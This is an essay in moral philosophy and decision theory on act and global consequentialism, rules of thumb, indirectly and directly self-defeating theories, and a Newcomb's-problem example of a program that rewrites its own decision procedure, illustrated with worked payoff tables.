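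On act consequentialism, as Thornley defines it, only acts are right or wrong. This still covers Nora's decision to adopt her habit, because adopting it is an act. Global consequentialists also assess the habit itself, along with motives and decision procedures. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends a view of this kind against the charge of inconsistency. Railton accepts that we can approve of Nora's habit and still say she was wrong to help on a day when refusing would have been better, since he thinks an act can be wrong even though it comes from the best disposition to have. That seems right, even though the two verdicts can look inconsistent, because the first compares habits Nora could have for years and the second compares yes with no on a single occasion.

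### The cost of deciding how to decide

Choosing between habit and calculation takes effort too. If settling the matter once takes 5 units of effort, Nora breaks even after five requests, because the habit gains her 1 unit each time compared with calculating. If she reopens the question at every request, using 0.5 units of effort each time, she gets 8.5, which is less than if she had never asked. It also seems that she should first decide whether the question is worth that effort, and before that whether this earlier decision is worth making, and so on, so that she would never answer her friend.

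Railton thinks standing dispositions stop the regress. Most of us already spend longer on a decision when it looks important or when we have a lot of information about it, without first deciding to do so. The regress is a problem only for someone who refuses to do anything until she has worked out that doing it is best. The regress doesn't affect the criterion, because an act can have the best consequences even if nobody has worked that out. But Railton's solution implies that every agent, however calculating, at some point relies on a way of deciding that it hasn't just chosen, as Nora may rely on one she picked up from her parents.

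Her habit will sometimes be harmful. Pettit mentions a friend who wants help moving a body rather than an apartment. He recommends "standby control", which means acting on a good disposition until some red flag makes us stop and consider the consequences. Suppose that one request in twenty is dangerous, that saying yes to it is worth −1, and that calculation still leads to a result worth 10 at a cost of 2:

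| Nora's way of deciding | Ordinary request | Dangerous request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always says yes** | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |
| **Always calculates** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Checks every request for danger (cost 0.5), and calculates if she finds it** | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.45 |
| **Says yes unless something alarms her, then calculates** | 9 | 8 | 8.95 |

Bernard Williams objected that people who follow rules of thumb must still keep looking out for exceptions, and that someone who does this has "one thought too many" to respond as a real friend. Pettit replies that being ready to notice a red flag doesn't require checking each time that there isn't one. The last two rows of the table differ in this way. His reply depends on Nora noticing danger without looking for it, but she doesn't have to be very good at this. If she misses half of the dangerous requests, she still averages about 8.73.

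*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* raises another difficulty. It argues that a consequentialist cannot simply adopt the decision procedures of people who reject consequentialism. One reason to suspect this is that Nora would drop her habit if it stopped having good consequences, and a simply loyal friend might not. Railton doesn't think such a condition spoils a relationship. In his example, Juan looks after his wife because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Juan's love seems genuine, though his disposition isn't quite the same as that of a husband who would never ask whether his way of life was defensible.

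### Theories that defeat their own aims

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who *try* to follow it achieve its aims less well than they would have without trying. The theory that everyone should do whatever is best for herself is an example. Fullhart (2023) explains in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that someone with purely self-interested motives can't have real friendships, which are among the best things in life. Parfit argued that this doesn't refute the theory. If we would achieve its aims better with other motives, it implies that we should acquire them, so it doesn't fail on its own terms.

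Railton tests this reply on an extreme case in which a demon controls the fate of the world and punishes people terribly to the extent that they don't follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, raises the less extreme possibility that consequentialists should give up calculating altogether. Railton takes the demon case to show only that a theory can be true in circumstances where we shouldn't accept it. Some philosophers object that we must always be able to recognise a true moral theory and teach it publicly without violating it. Railton answers that this requirement assumes consequentialism is false, because it exempts the teaching of moral theories from assessment by consequences.

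This is a fair defence of the criterion. But if the conversion succeeds, the decision to convert is the last one the agent makes using the criterion.

A theory is *directly* self-defeating if people who *successfully* follow it achieve its aims less well than if they hadn't followed it. Better habits of thought can't solve this problem, because nobody has miscalculated or become distracted. Fullhart gives the example of a new commune. You propose a plan, P, under which each member individually does the best he can for everyone's autonomy and flourishing. Someone else shows that life would go far better if everyone followed her plan, P*. You reply that you never denied this and said only that *each* member ought to follow P, but this doesn't impress the others.

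Both claims could be true. Suppose that under P each member tends a private plot, which produces 5. Under P*, they all farm one large field, which produces 10 for each member but nothing if anyone stays away. If the others are tending their plots, a member who goes to the field alone reduces the total by 5. So P is the best that each can do while the others follow it, even though they would all have twice as much under P*.

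Fullhart argues that the two claims are consistent because they compare different options. From what he calls the Act Perspective, each person takes what the others will do as given, while from the Pattern Perspective, we compare combinations of everyone's actions. He thinks only the Act Perspective should guide anyone's choice, since the Pattern Perspective ignores information the agent has. In one of his examples, a dictator's 100,000 subjects wear bracelets that usually make revolt impossible, and one day the bracelets stop working. If everyone removes them, the regime will fall, but if anyone keeps hers on, those who removed theirs will face torture and death. Even if each person were 99.99% likely to remove hers, independently of the rest, the chance that all the others would do so is about 1 in 22,000, so each should keep hers on.

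Fullhart still uses the Pattern Perspective to assign blame. Professor Procrastinate should decline a review that he isn't going to write, but we can blame him for not writing it, because he easily could. Fullhart concludes that direct self-defeat is no reason to reject a theory of what we ought to do all things considered. He sets indirect self-defeat aside and allows that theories of a particular domain may have to meet further conditions. Parfit thought that moral theories do, because they have to answer the question of how we should *all* act. *Self-Defeat, Publicity, and Incoherence* (2002) also argues that self-defeat is not a good reason to reject a theory, because treating it as one has intolerable implications.

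The argument works well for the bracelets, because the subjects have no time to talk. But in the commune, the members are still discussing what to do, so nobody has to take the others' choices as given. If arguing for P* would bring everyone to the field, arguing for it is the best thing each member can do, even from the Act Perspective. So P is bad advice at the meeting and becomes good advice only if it turns out that the others won't cooperate.

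### An agent that rewrites itself

People usually change their habits slowly, but a computer program might replace its whole decision procedure at once. Suppose a program that follows causal decision theory will face Newcomb's problem. On Wednesday, the predictor will read the program's code and fill the opaque box only if she expects the program to take just that box. The program will choose on Friday.

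On Tuesday, the program can rewrite itself to take only the opaque box. This would cause the predictor to find a one-boxer when she reads the code. The causal formula values rewriting at $990,000 and not rewriting at $11,000, the same figures the evidential formula gave for taking one box and taking both. So causal decision theory itself recommends rewriting if it costs less than $979,000. By Thursday, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so rewriting would only make the program leave $1,000 behind.

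The program also has to decide how far the change should go. Suppose another predictor read its code on Monday and will play the same game with it. Nothing the program does on Tuesday can affect what she put in her box. The best successor by the causal formula therefore takes one box from Wednesday's predictor and both from Monday's. A functional decision theorist would take one box each time. A causal theorist can defend treating two equally accurate predictors differently, though it may seem arbitrary, on the ground that the rewriting can influence only Wednesday's prediction.

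On Tuesday, the choice rule applies to the program that does the rewriting, because that program controls whether the rewriting happens. The successor's choice on Friday is one of the consequences of rewriting. On Friday, the successor is the one choosing, and just as Nora can act wrongly out of the best habit, it makes a $1,000 mistake by the causal formula, though not by its own procedure.

The program can't get the million by writing a successor that still evaluates its own design by the causal formula and can change that design. On Thursday, such a successor would change itself back to gain $1,000, and a predictor who foresaw this on Wednesday would leave the box empty. The new procedure therefore has to stay in place even when the causal formula favors dropping it, as a resolute chooser's plan does.

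In this example, the program and its successor both want money. If rewriting also changes an agent's aims, it matters whose ranking we use. Fullhart takes from Hedden the case of a Russian nobleman who is left-wing at 20 and knows he will be right-wing at 60. At 20 he can commit $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the same amount to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to give, whatever he does at the other. But if he gives both times, the gifts cancel out, and at both ages he thinks that is worse than giving at neither age.

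If the nobleman could make himself permanently left-wing at 20, he would give only to the left, which is the result he most wants at that age. Under the choice rule, he should do it, because he is the one choosing and the ranking of results is his. The right-winger he would otherwise have become would rank that result last. At 60, he would be glad of the change, but this is poor evidence that it was right, because an agent that can rewrite its aims can make itself glad of almost anything.

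An agent that accepts the rule as its criterion is therefore committed to judging its ways of choosing by their consequences whenever it can choose between them, but not to saying that it should choose its actions by their consequences. Railton points out that a consequentialist who recommended one way of deciding regardless of its consequences would contradict himself. An agent that merely happens to choose by consequences, like a chess program, has no such commitment, since it may have no view about how anyone should choose.
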